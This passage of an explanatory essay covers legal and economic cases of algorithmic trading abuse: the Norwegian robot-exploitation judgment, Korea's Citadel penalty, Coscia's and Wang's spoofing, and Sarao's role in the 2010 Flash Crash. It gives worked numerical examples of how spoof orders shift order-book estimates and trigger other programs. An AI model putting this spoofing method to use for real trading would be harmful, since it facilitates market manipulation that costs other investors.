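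On this last point Webster relied on the experts' view that the men had misled nobody else. If they had bought everything on offer at the best price, others might have concluded that the share was too cheap, but they usually bought less and so gave no such signal. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier finding that the same trades could have misled other investors. She may have meant that the trades were capable of misleading people but unlikely to do so, though she did not explain this in her opinion.

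Finally, Webster argued that a firm might reasonably choose a simple trading program even though others could learn to profit from it, because a better program could cost more than the losses it prevented. Webster was therefore reluctant to use criminal law to limit how other investors adapt to a pattern a firm has programmed in advance.

Webster did not find that Timber Hill had made this choice. The firm changed the robot's behaviour, which may mean that it had been unaware of the weakness, or that the losses had grown larger than it would accept. The argument supports caution about the law better than it describes what happened in this case. Webster reached her conclusion only "with doubt".

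### The dissent

Judges Endresen and Falkanger sided with Webster, so the court acquitted the men by three votes to two. Judge Tønder, joined by Judge Tjomsland, would have convicted them.

Tønder accepted that an unwritten exception might exist but thought it had to be narrow. Norway had adopted the ban so that the same rules would apply across the European market, and its government had acknowledged that it could not be more lenient than the directive allowed. Earlier Norwegian law had tolerated some trades that moved prices, such as those meant to stabilise a share after a company issued new stock. Unlike the day traders' orders, those trades had some purpose besides profiting from the price movement.

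Tønder also did not accept that the men had done the market a service by exposing a flaw, since they had exploited it repeatedly until they were discovered. If they had wanted to reveal it, they could have told the regulator and asked whether they were allowed to continue.

The defence had compared the robot to a bad trader, whom anyone is free to outwit. Tønder thought the comparison failed because a human trader would soon notice the steady losses and change tactics. The robot could not, and the people responsible for it had not noticed, so the men were able to repeat the method for months, creating artificial prices each time. This distinction is the strongest part of the dissent, but it does not settle how much protection a firm deserves if it fails to supervise its program. Webster would presumably have answered that the firm should bear the losses from its choice.

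Tønder also doubted that only Timber Hill had been harmed. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a large Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products. It made no difference to Tønder that the men were small traders, since they had traded this way as a business. He also questioned whether "full openness" accurately described what they had done.

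The judges also disagreed about how much weight to give the industry's opinion. According to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, traders in Norway had come to see the pair as Robin Hood figures who beat big financial firms at their own game. Tønder thought it unclear whether the men's defenders approved of the method or were unconcerned because the sums were small. In any case, he said, it was up to the regulator to decide which practices were acceptable.

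In his presentation, Knudsen asked whether people were now free to manipulate a market whenever the other party was a robot. The judgment did not go that far. All five judges found that the men had manipulated the market, and the majority was in doubt and weighed only the facts of this case. The judgment therefore leaves open how a court would treat a larger trader, or one whose trades misled more people. Knudsen also pointed to a then forthcoming EU regulation on market abuse, and to the possibility of making traders give up their profits without a criminal conviction.

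### South Korea's penalty on Citadel Securities

In January 2023, South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) announced a penalty of 11.88 billion won, then about $9.7 million, against a much larger trader for disturbing the market with high-frequency trading. It was the country's first penalty for this kind of trading. The FSC's *SFC Imposes Penalty Surcharge on Overseas-based Financial Investment Entity for Market Disturbance* (2023) calls the trader only "securities firm A", but Reuters' *S.Korea fines Citadel Securities for stock algorithm trading breaches* (2023) identifies it as the US firm Citadel Securities.

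The FSC objected to trades in 264 stocks between October 2017 and May 2018, spread over 6,796 trading periods. In these periods the firm used immediate-or-cancel orders, which trade at once or disappear, to rapidly buy all the shares on offer at the best ask, then at the next price, and so on. Where this left a gap between the best bid and the best ask, the firm placed buy orders inside the gap, which raised the best bid, and then cancelled them. In one case in May 2018, it sent 19 immediate-or-cancel orders and 15 buy orders inside the gap, and the share price rose by about 3.5% in roughly a minute.

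The purchases resemble momentum ignition, though a firm that wanted shares quickly might also buy everything on offer at several prices in a row. The cancelled bids could be a form of spoofing if the firm never meant them to trade. But the FSC's announcement doesn't identify a particular program as the target or describe a sale at the higher price, so the Korean case is much weaker evidence of exploitation than the Norwegian one.

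Several facts that helped the Norwegians were absent in Korea. Citadel Securities traded more than 500 billion won a day on average, across about 1,400 stocks. It bought all the shares offered at the best price, the kind of purchase that the Norwegian experts had singled out as misleading to other investors. The FSC found a considerable risk that ordinary investors would wrongly think a share was in active demand, and said the market did not generally accept the method. It also complained that the firm had not handed over the source code that might have explained its strategy.

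The two cases also involved different legal standards. The Norwegians faced prison for market manipulation. The FSC used a rule, in force since July 2015, that imposes financial penalties for conduct that harms the market but is less serious than traditional unfair trading. It relied on findings that the trades were likely to distort prices and could mislead others. The different outcomes therefore do not show that Korean authorities would have convicted the Norwegian day traders.

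The Korean penalty may not survive either. Citadel Securities challenged it and won in a lower court, and by late April 2026 the regulators had appealed (Park, 2026, *Financial regulator's sanctions tested by mounting wave of courtroom battles*). The ruling may be overturned, since Korean regulators won on appeal in two recent cases over illegal short selling after losing in the lower court.

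## Michael Coscia's spoofing program

The Oslo day traders had to buy real shares to raise the robot's quotes, but Michael Coscia moved other traders' prices with orders he planned to cancel. He ran a high-frequency trading firm called Panther Energy Trading and traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In November 2015 he became the first person convicted under the US law against spoofing. The programmer who wrote his software testified at the trial, so the courts had an unusually detailed account of how the method worked and what it was for.

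### Why programs respond to false orders

Many trading programs predict the next price from the balance of the order book. When far more units are waiting to buy than to sell, a few purchases can use up everything on offer at the best ask, so the price is more likely to rise than to fall. One simple way to turn this into a number is the size-weighted price:

(bid size × ask price + ask size × bid price) / total size.

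The formula multiplies each price by the size on the opposite side of the book, so a large number of buyers raises the estimate towards the ask.

Suppose 50 units are waiting to buy at 100.00 and 50 to sell at 100.02. The estimate is 100.010, halfway between the two prices. Five of the units for sale belong to a spoofer, who adds a false order to buy 500 units at 100.00. The estimate becomes (550 × 100.02 + 50 × 100.00) / 600, or about 100.018.

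An execution algorithm with units to buy might pay the ask only when the ask is within half a cent of the estimate. At first the ask was a cent above the estimate, so the algorithm waited. Now the gap is less than a fifth of a cent, so the algorithm buys all 50 units at the ask, including the spoofer's five. The spoofer then cancels the false order.

Once other traders have refilled the book, the spoofer can do the same in reverse. It offers to buy five units at 100.00 and posts false orders to sell 500 at 100.02. The estimate falls to about 100.002, and another program sells to the spoofer, which has now made two cents on each of its five units. An honest market maker can earn the same spread, but it has to wait for buyers and sellers to arrive, and the price may move against it while it waits.

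| False units added to the bid | Size-weighted price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0100 |
| 50 | 100.0133 |
| 100 | 100.0150 |
| 500 | 100.0183 |
| 5,000 | 100.0198 |

In this example, 100 false units would have been enough to trigger the purchase. Each additional unit moves the estimate less than the one before, but adds the same amount to what the spoofer would have to buy if someone accepted the false order.

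Researchers often express the same idea as the order book's imbalance, which is the bid size minus the ask size, divided by their sum. The imbalance ranges from −1 to 1, and the size-weighted price is the midpoint plus half the spread times the imbalance. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) points to a large literature that uses imbalance to predict the next trade or price move.

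They also explain why real spoofers, unlike the one in the example above, rarely post false orders at the best price. An execution algorithm seeking to make a large trade cheaply might fill the whole order. Spoofers therefore tend to place their orders deeper in the book, far enough away to be fairly safe but close enough to affect the price. This can still work because programs may count orders at several price levels. Tao and colleagues (2022) estimated the weight of each level and found that it did not steadily decline with distance from the best price.

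Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on orders for Bitcoin and Ether at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It predicts how a new order will change the likely price movement over the next second, given the order's size and distance from the midpoint. They used it to estimate what a spoofer could expect to gain from each order submitted over four days. By this measure, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. This suggests that the opportunity is common, but it doesn't show how many of those orders were false.

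### Five contracts on one side, hundreds on the other

Coscia told US regulators that he got the idea when he noticed on his screen that more trading tended to happen when one side of the order book was larger than the other. He had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, write two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Judge Ripple's opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes how they traded.

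Coscia's software first placed a small order that he wanted to fill, sometimes for only five contracts. It then placed orders for fifty or more contracts on the opposite side of the book, at prices that moved quickly towards the small order's price. In one round of copper trading, it offered to sell five contracts at a quoted price of 32,755, slightly above the market. It then placed large buy orders at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, each one price step above the last, and the five contracts sold.

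To profit, Coscia had to buy the contracts back for less. The software bid for five contracts at 32,750 and placed orders to sell 184 contracts in total, first at 32,770 and then at 32,765. Someone sold it five contracts almost immediately, and it cancelled the large sell orders. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on each of the five contracts.

Coscia's software repeated this tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks, starting in August 2011. It placed more than 450,000 large orders and made about $1.4 million, or roughly three dollars per large order. At times these orders exposed him to as much as $50 million in trades he did not want.

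Because the large orders came so close to the market price, they were persuasive but also easy to fill. Coscia protected himself with speed. Park testified that the software cancelled a large order in any of three circumstances:

- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds;
- another trader had filled part of the large order;
- the small order had traded in full.

According to one analysis that the court cited, only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed in the book for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

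Park also said that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market, which Park took to mean that Coscia wanted other algorithms to react. This makes the case good evidence of exploitation, because Coscia had a rough model of how other programs reacted to the order book and based his own on it. Unlike the Oslo traders, he did not need to know which program would respond or exactly how.

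Witnesses from three trading firms described their losses from Coscia's spoofing. Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour, and the head of XTX Markets thought his firm had probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". According to other testimony, Coscia's large orders had tricked algorithms, and some traders had left the market because of them.

### What the law prohibits

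Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The provision covers any trading practice that is spoofing, or "is of the character of, or is commonly known to the trade as" spoofing. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". Knowingly violating the ban is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

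This made cases much easier to prove. According to a memorandum on the case by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, earlier law required the regulator to show that a trader could influence the price, intended to do so, and had caused an artificial price. Under the new provision, the regulator only has to show that the trader intended to cancel the order before it traded, whether or not the price moved.

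The older approach could protect traders whose offers were real. In a 2009 case about propane, a federal court in Texas dismissed a claim that traders had misled the market with high bids, because they had been willing and able to buy whatever anyone sold them. Coscia tried to use that decision in his defence. He argued that his orders were genuine offers that anyone could accept, and other traders often did.

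Ripple thought that Coscia had confused "illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". The orders were real in that Coscia would have had to honour them, but they gave a false impression of demand because he did not want them filled and had paid for software to avoid it.

Coscia also argued that the provision was too vague to enforce. He said that Congress, by putting "spoofing" in quotation marks and referring to usage in the trade, must have assumed that traders already agreed on a meaning, and that they did not. The court replied that the words in parentheses defined the term, so traders' understanding of it did not matter.

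The majority in the Norwegian case had given the industry's opinion far more weight, but the American court was dealing with a narrower offence and had less reason to look for an unwritten exception.

### How the court inferred intent

The definition requires prosecutors to prove what a trader intended when placing an order. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. He cancelled about 99.9% of his large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only venue for which prosecutors charged him. That difference alone would have been weak evidence of intent.

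The contrast between his own large and small orders was much stronger. On the Chicago exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. On the Intercontinental Exchange, about 52% of his 6,782 small orders traded, compared with 0.5% of his 24,814 large ones. John Redman, a compliance director there, testified that traders normally use one order size with one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader Redman's team had looked at in that period who had two order sizes with two different cancellation rates.

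Coscia's average order was also about 16 times as large as his average trade. For other traders, the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 2.64. So he showed the market far more interest in buying and selling than he acted on.

Coscia's better argument was that many lawful orders also come with instructions for cancelling them. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is cancelled unless it can trade in full immediately. If that is legal, it is not obvious why an instruction to cancel an order after 100 milliseconds should be a crime.

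Ripple answered that traders use fill-or-kill and stop-loss orders because they want to trade under certain conditions, while Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. The three cancellation conditions support this distinction. A fill-or-kill order is cancelled if it cannot trade, but Coscia's program cancelled each large order if it began to trade, or when its time limit expired if it did not.

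The third condition is also hard to explain innocently. A market maker that has just sold five contracts usually wants to buy some back, but Coscia's software responded to such a sale by cancelling its offers to buy. That makes sense if those offers were only meant to help sell the five contracts.

A few large orders traded before the software could cancel them. This is consistent with the court's conclusion, because Coscia could still have meant to cancel them.

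A trader who uses a program chooses the conditions for cancelling before it sends any order, so he would find it harder to claim a change of mind than someone who places an order by hand and withdraws it a second later. In Coscia's case those conditions amounted to a written plan, and Park's testimony explained why he wanted it. Regulators asked Coscia why the software protected the large orders from being filled but not the small ones. "That's just how it was programmed," he said. At trial he added that cancelling the large orders reduced his risk, which is true, but he could have avoided that risk altogether by not placing them.

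The court relied on the program's design, the testimony and the trading record together, and said that no single piece of such evidence necessarily proves spoofing. It upheld Coscia's conviction and his 36-month prison sentence on 7 August 2017. Coscia had settled civil cases with American and British regulators and the Chicago exchange in 2013, which cost him and his firm about $4.5 million in total.

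The ruling is less helpful in less extreme cases. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted that traders have legitimate reasons to design some orders that are unlikely to be filled, as both sides had accepted in court. The firm also said the opinion does not make clear whether a jury could become suspicious of a trader whose average order was five times the size of its average trade.

### Is spoofing only a bluff?

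Some scholars think spoofing should be legal. Cooper and colleagues (2016) defended it partly by comparing it with the common practice of splitting up a large order, which hardly anyone considers wrong even though it also hides a trader's intentions. Other defenders compare it with bluffing in poker. A false order is a binding offer until its owner cancels it, so anyone who suspects a bluff can call it by trading against it. In their view, traders don't owe one another the truth about what they want to buy, and those who try to guess do so at their own risk.

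On this view, spoofing mainly hurts programs that make money by reading other people's orders. It might even help large investors. If many large orders were false, anticipating orders would be riskier, and a pension fund might buy more cheaply. The trial offers some support for the first claim, since the three firms whose losses the court described were all sophisticated trading firms. But prosecutors chose those witnesses, and such firms are better than most investors at tracing small losses to particular trades.

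Hersch (2020) replied that spoofing differs from splitting an order because it distorts public information. The defenders answer that both practices conceal a trader's private intentions and affect prices. But they overlook that a spoofer gives other traders false information about demand, while a fund that splits its order leaves them with less information.

Spoofing also causes losses for programs that aren't trying to get ahead of others. The buyer in the worked example is an execution algorithm that could be trading for a pension fund. It uses the order book to decide when to trade, and the false order makes it pay the ask when it would otherwise have waited for a better price. Market makers also use the book to set their quotes. If they trust it less, they may widen their spreads or stop quoting, which makes trading more expensive for everyone.

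Defenders of spoofing expect most fast traders to stay, because those traders have other ways to make money and can learn to discount suspicious orders. How large each effect would be is an empirical question, but no major exchange openly allows spoofing, so researchers have mostly studied it in simulated markets.

The comparison with poker also fits Coscia's conduct badly. A poker player who bluffs has to leave the chips on the table while the opponent decides whether to call, but Coscia's software usually canceled its spoof orders before anyone could trade against them, and began canceling them as soon as any part was filled. An exchange could make spoofing more like poker by requiring every order to stay in the book for a minimum time, but the spoofer would then face much larger losses and might well give up.

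### Later cases

By the time of Coscia's appeal, US prosecutors had brought at least two other spoofing cases. They accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of helping to cause the Flash Crash of 2010. They also charged Aleksandr Milrud, a Canadian who pleaded guilty in September 2015 to recruiting traders overseas to place and cancel stock orders. In September 2020, a large bank, JPMorgan Chase, also admitted that it had spoofed the markets for precious metals futures and US government bonds. It agreed to pay $920 million, the largest spoofing penalty up to that time.

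In June 2026, the hedge fund founder Mingran Wang pleaded guilty to securities fraud involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He agreed to give up more than $1.3 million and faced up to five years in prison. The provision that Coscia broke covers futures, but Wang traded American depositary receipts, which represent shares in foreign companies and trade in the United States. The authorities therefore relied on general laws against securities fraud and manipulation.

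Wang chose more than 150 thinly traded securities. The SEC's civil complaint (2026) described his trading in shares of the Japanese company Mabuchi Motor. On the morning of 23 January 2023, the best ask was $7.38. Wang offered 100 shares at $7.33, cancelled the offer after four seconds, offered 100 at $7.28, and kept lowering his price. In less than half a minute he brought the best ask down to about $7.04 and the midpoint to $6.86. He then bought 4,400 shares at roughly that midpoint through an account at another broker.

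The next day he raised the best bid in the same way and sold all 4,400 shares at prices between $7.15 and $7.205, making about $1,270 over the two days. His trades were the only ones in the security on either day.

Wang used small false orders to fill large genuine ones, the reverse of Coscia's method. Coscia's false orders were large because he was trying to change the balance of a busy order book. Wang traded in a nearly empty book, where he could change the best price itself with an order for 100 shares, then trade 44 times that amount. Anyone who treated the midpoint as a fair price was relying on an offer that Wang was about to withdraw.

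Wang's own notes were evidence of his intent, as Coscia's software had been in the earlier case. In one note, he wrote that the "most important thing is to hide" and listed ways to do it, including varying the size of his trades, how long he held the shares and which securities he chose. Large investors disguise their orders in much the same way, though Wang was hiding from brokers and regulators. He also planned to accept some losses so that his trading would look less suspicious.

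The SEC settled another case in 2026 with Frank Cerisano, whom it accused of spoofing stocks from May 2021 to April 2025. The SEC said he agreed, without admitting the allegations, to pay back about $1.1 million with interest and to pay a penalty of about $335,000.

A case that rests on trading records alone can be much less certain. In October 2026, the market surveillance firm Solidus Labs flagged more than $170 million in suspicious orders that two accounts had placed over three days in March on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency trading venue. Most were in contracts that track the price of oil. Vocemundi's *Trade.xyz* (2026), which summarises press accounts of the analysis, gives an example from 9 March in which about $17 million in sell orders were cancelled while about $425,000 in purchases went through. Solidus estimated the profit over the three days at $119,000.

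The pattern resembles Coscia's, with large orders on one side and much smaller trades on the other. Hyperliquid's developer pointed out that anyone can inspect every order, cancellation and trade, because the venue records them on a blockchain, a public ledger. But the ledger does not show who was behind the two accounts or what instructions they gave any software they used. Solidus did not confirm that the traders intended to cancel the orders when they placed them.

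## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell about 600 points in five minutes and then quickly recovered. It had already lost more than 300 points that day as economic news from Europe worsened, but no news explains the sudden plunge. Navinder Sarao, the British trader whom US prosecutors charged with spoofing in 2015, later admitted manipulating an important futures market that day. The official explanation of the crash, published before anyone had accused him, centres on an ordinary execution algorithm whose owner was not trying to mislead anyone.

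### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published a joint report on the crash on 30 September 2010. It is the main source for what happened and is listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Times below are New York time, an hour ahead of Chicago.

The crash began on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. Prices had been falling for hours, and sellers were already having trouble finding buyers.

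At 2:32, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to reduce its exposure to shares. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale of similar size using methods that also took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about twenty minutes this time.

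High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts. They did not want to keep it, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts. Together with Waddell & Reed's program and other sellers, they drove the E-mini down about 3% in those minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, this also pushed SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share, down 3%.

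By 2:45, orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. Fast traders were now buying from one another and reselling almost at once, which the joint report calls a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined position grew by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

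At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that this safeguard acts when filling the waiting orders would move the price by more than six index points, and that trading restarts with an auction. The E-mini soon began to recover, and by 2:55 it had returned to its level before the plunge. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, so it sold more than half of the order afterwards, mostly while prices were rising.

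Many individual shares fell further before they recovered. Market makers' programs had paused or cut back their trading because prices were moving so strangely, and some orders to sell traded against "stub quotes", which are token offers at absurd prices that market makers used to satisfy a duty to quote. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Most shares were trading fairly normally by 3:00.

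### The volume feedback loop

Waddell & Reed's program sold faster when trading volume rose. This is usually sensible, because high volume often means that many investors want to trade. But on 6 May, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts around. Each pass added to the volume, so the program sold faster, which gave the fast traders more contracts to pass around and raised the volume again.

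A small calculation shows how strong this loop can be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each contract from the program *k* times before it reaches someone who will keep it. If the program sells *s* contracts this minute, total volume is 10,000 + (1 + *k*)*s*, and next minute the program sells

0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + *k*)*s*].

The table starts with sales of 900 contracts in the first minute, which is 9% of the other investors' volume.

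| Resales of each contract (*k*) | Contracts sold in the tenth minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989 | 76 |
| 4 | 1,636 | 47 |
| 8 | 4,161 | 20 |
| 10 | 8,606 | 13 |

If each contract is resold four times, the program's sales settle at about 1,640 contracts a minute. With more than about ten resales, they keep rising, because each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one extra contract in the next minute. All the figures except the 9% are invented, and they assume that the program counts its own trades. They also hold other investors' trading constant, although it rose sharply that day, so they can't show how much of the program's actual speed came from the loop.

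Trading in the last seconds before the halt suggests that the loop mattered. Fast traders traded 27,000 contracts, and that volume alone would have led the program to sell about 2,400 more over the next minute. Yet the fast traders' own net purchases in those seconds came to only about 200 contracts.

Waddell & Reed denied disrupting the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that its sales were only about 1% of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day, that it was probably one of about 250 firms trading during the sell-off, and that the market normally absorbs orders of this size easily.

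The 1% figure is correct but not very informative, because the program did all its selling in about twenty minutes and never bought. The joint report compares it with other investors who were changing their holdings rather than just trading in and out. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group, including the program, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, which was less than half of the selling but more than the gap of 30,000 between sales and purchases.

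This supports the view that the program was the main trigger, though it would probably have done much less damage on a calmer day. Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014) likewise describes a single large sale hitting a market already short of buyers. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded from the joint report that "there was no one culprit."

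### Fast traders behaved much as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell on 6 May. Using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade, they classified the most active short-term traders as high-frequency traders and compared how those accounts traded that day with how they had traded on the previous three days. The result suggests that the traders' programs did not malfunction and that their owners did not change tactics to profit from the panic.

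Normal behaviour could still make the crash worse. High-frequency traders get rid of contracts quickly, which works well if a buyer arrives soon. But when nearly everyone is selling, the most likely buyer is another high-frequency trader who also does not want to hold contracts. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but added to it by the way they responded to the selling. According to slides by Kirilenko and colleagues, traders who move in and out of the market as opportunities arise finally took the unwanted contracts, but wanted a huge discount.

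Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* adds that the firms buying from Waddell & Reed generally used similar algorithms. So a sale that made one firm cautious made the others cautious too, and they all pushed the price in the same direction. A market can have hundreds of programs but far fewer distinct strategies.

### Sarao's layering program

Sarao traded from London through his own company, where he was the only employee. In June 2009 he asked for changes to the off-the-shelf software he used to trade the E-mini. In emails quoted in the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), he requested a "cancel if close function", which would withdraw an order when the market price came near it. He also wanted the program to cancel the rest of an order as soon as anyone filled a small part of it. Michael Coscia's software used the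 same condition, among others, two years later.

The resulting program typically placed four to six large sell orders, one price step apart, starting at least three or four steps above the best ask. The program moved the orders as the market moved, so they stayed visible in the order book but were unlikely to be filled. Because they were further from the market price than Coscia's false orders, they could last for hours instead of a fraction of a second.

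The CFTC analysed twelve days on which it said Sarao had moved the price. His layered orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with 7 for other traders' orders, and the program modified each one an average of 161 times. While the orders were in place, he typically sold contracts and bought them back at a lower price. After cancelling the orders, he bought contracts and sold them as the price recovered. He made about $6.4 million over the twelve days.

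One of those days was 6 May 2010. Sarao first used the program for six minutes that morning. At 12:17 p.m. Eastern time he turned it on again with five orders totaling 3,000 contracts, and at about 2:13 he added a sixth, which brought the total to 3,600. These orders represented $170 million to $200 million of apparent selling and made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., when they were almost as large as all the buy orders combined. The E-mini began its 3% drop about a minute later and fell most steeply five minutes after he cancelled.

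Sarao also placed 135 orders by hand between 1:33 and 2:45, each for 188 or 289 contracts, and cancelled all but three before any part traded. Almost all were meant to look like further selling. According to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015), the exchange messaged him that day that traders had to enter all orders in good faith. In March he had told the exchange that he was only showing a friend what "high-frequency geeks" did all day on the other side of the market.

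In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes his settlement of the civil case. A court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million and banned him from trading in the markets the CFTC regulates. In the settlement he admitted that on 6 May he had created artificial prices and contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. His layering program modified its orders more than 81,000 times that day, and only 81 contracts traded.

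### Did Sarao help cause the crash?

The case against Sarao is that he made the order book look much more lopsided than it was, and that this imbalance helped to scare off buyers before the crash. His records and admissions strongly support the first claim. His admission is weak evidence for the second, because he knew which orders he had placed but not how other people's programs had responded. For that claim, the settlement relied on the regulators' preliminary findings from May 2010, which concerned the imbalance in general.

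The timing also makes it harder to blame Sarao for the crash. According to the CFTC, the price typically rebounded after he cancelled his layered orders, but on 6 May it collapsed. His orders could still have mattered if more than two hours of apparent selling had already driven buyers away. Terrence Hendershott, an economist who gave evidence for the CFTC, argued that the orders had contributed to the conditions before the crash. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* objects that anyone who places an order contributes to one side of the order book or the other.

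In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tried to measure the effect using every change to the ten visible price levels of the E-mini order book. The book was unusually lopsided in the half hour before the crash, but only from about the fifth price level outwards. Closer to the market price, where orders are more likely to trade, it was fairly balanced.

They then used data from 34 days in 2010 and 2011 to test whether an imbalance in the order book predicted the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at the fourth to seventh price levels, a typical amount for Sarao's program, was associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points. By comparison, the E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the minutes before the halt. When they excluded 6 May, the estimated effect shrank by more than a third and was no longer statistically significant.

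That comparison is a little unfair to the CFTC, because Sarao's orders were in the book for over two hours, not five seconds. If the larger estimate applied to every five seconds between 12:17 and 2:40, and grew in proportion to the size of his orders, the total effect would be about 0.3%. This is no longer negligible, but the E-mini fell 3.6% over the same period, so his orders would explain less than a tenth of even the decline before the crash.

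farmdoc daily reached a similar conclusion from Sarao's usual effect on prices, which was about one price step or less. It pointed out that he needed an enormous number of trades to make the roughly $40 million that the CFTC said he had earned over several years.

Averages from other days can't fully rule out a larger effect on 6 May, when the market was much more fragile. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some programs might have reacted to imbalances deep in the order book and helped to drive other traders away. Nobody outside the firms concerned knows what those programs did. But if Sarao's small push was enough to cause the crash, many other actions that day might have been enough too, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that he could not have foreseen the result. He probably made prices somewhat worse before the crash, but it seems unlikely that he was an important cause of it.

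### A simulated crash without deception

Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulation to see whether a crash could happen without any false orders. It has two identical fast traders and a single agent that represents everyone else by buying, selling and posting orders at random. If the price has dropped by at least two steps over the last two periods, a fast trader sells to every buyer at the best bid and posts new quotes one step lower. It does the reverse when the price rises.

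Each simulation covers about 17 minutes, and a price rise or fall of at least 5% within a minute counts as a crash. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each setting, first with balanced trading and then with extra selling to represent Waddell & Reed's order.

| Share of turns taken by ordinary traders | Crashes with balanced trading | Crashes with extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
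| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 5% | 87% | 95% |

Extra selling makes crashes more common, but the number of ordinary traders matters much more. Once most ordinary traders have left, two price moves in the same direction are enough to trigger the fast traders, and too few other orders arrive to stop them.

The simulation shows that deception isn't necessary for a crash, but it is weak evidence about what happened in 2010. The researchers programmed its fast traders to chase price movements, and don't present them as an accurate description of real firms. Real markets also don't crash in half of all 17-minute periods, even though fast traders do a large share of the trading.

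### When the links between markets broke

The joint report treats the shortage of buyers in the E-mini and the later shortage in individual shares as two separate crises. *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) puts more weight on the connection between markets. Normally, if a large seller pushes the E-mini's price down relative to SPY's, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY, which lets the seller reach buyers in both markets. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller is left with only the buyers in its own market (Menkveld, 2017).

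Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown to about 2:44:27, a minute before the halt, and find that prices did not line up again until about 2:53. At the worst point, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than others were bidding for SPY. Waddell & Reed did most of its selling after the breakdown. Whatever part its program played in causing the crash, the company was also one of the main losers. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen puts the cost to the company at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of its order.

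The E-mini had already fallen about 3% by 2:44, so the breakdown can't have started the decline. It fits the last and steepest part of the decline much better, and it also fits the futures' slower recovery compared with SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

It is not clear why the arbitrageurs stopped. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to price changes in Chicago within about eight milliseconds, right up to the halt, so a communications failure is unlikely to be the reason. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the arbitrageurs reached limits on the size of their positions. As prices fell, each profitable trade added to the futures these firms had bought and the SPY they had sold, and prices never rose for long enough to let them unwind those positions.

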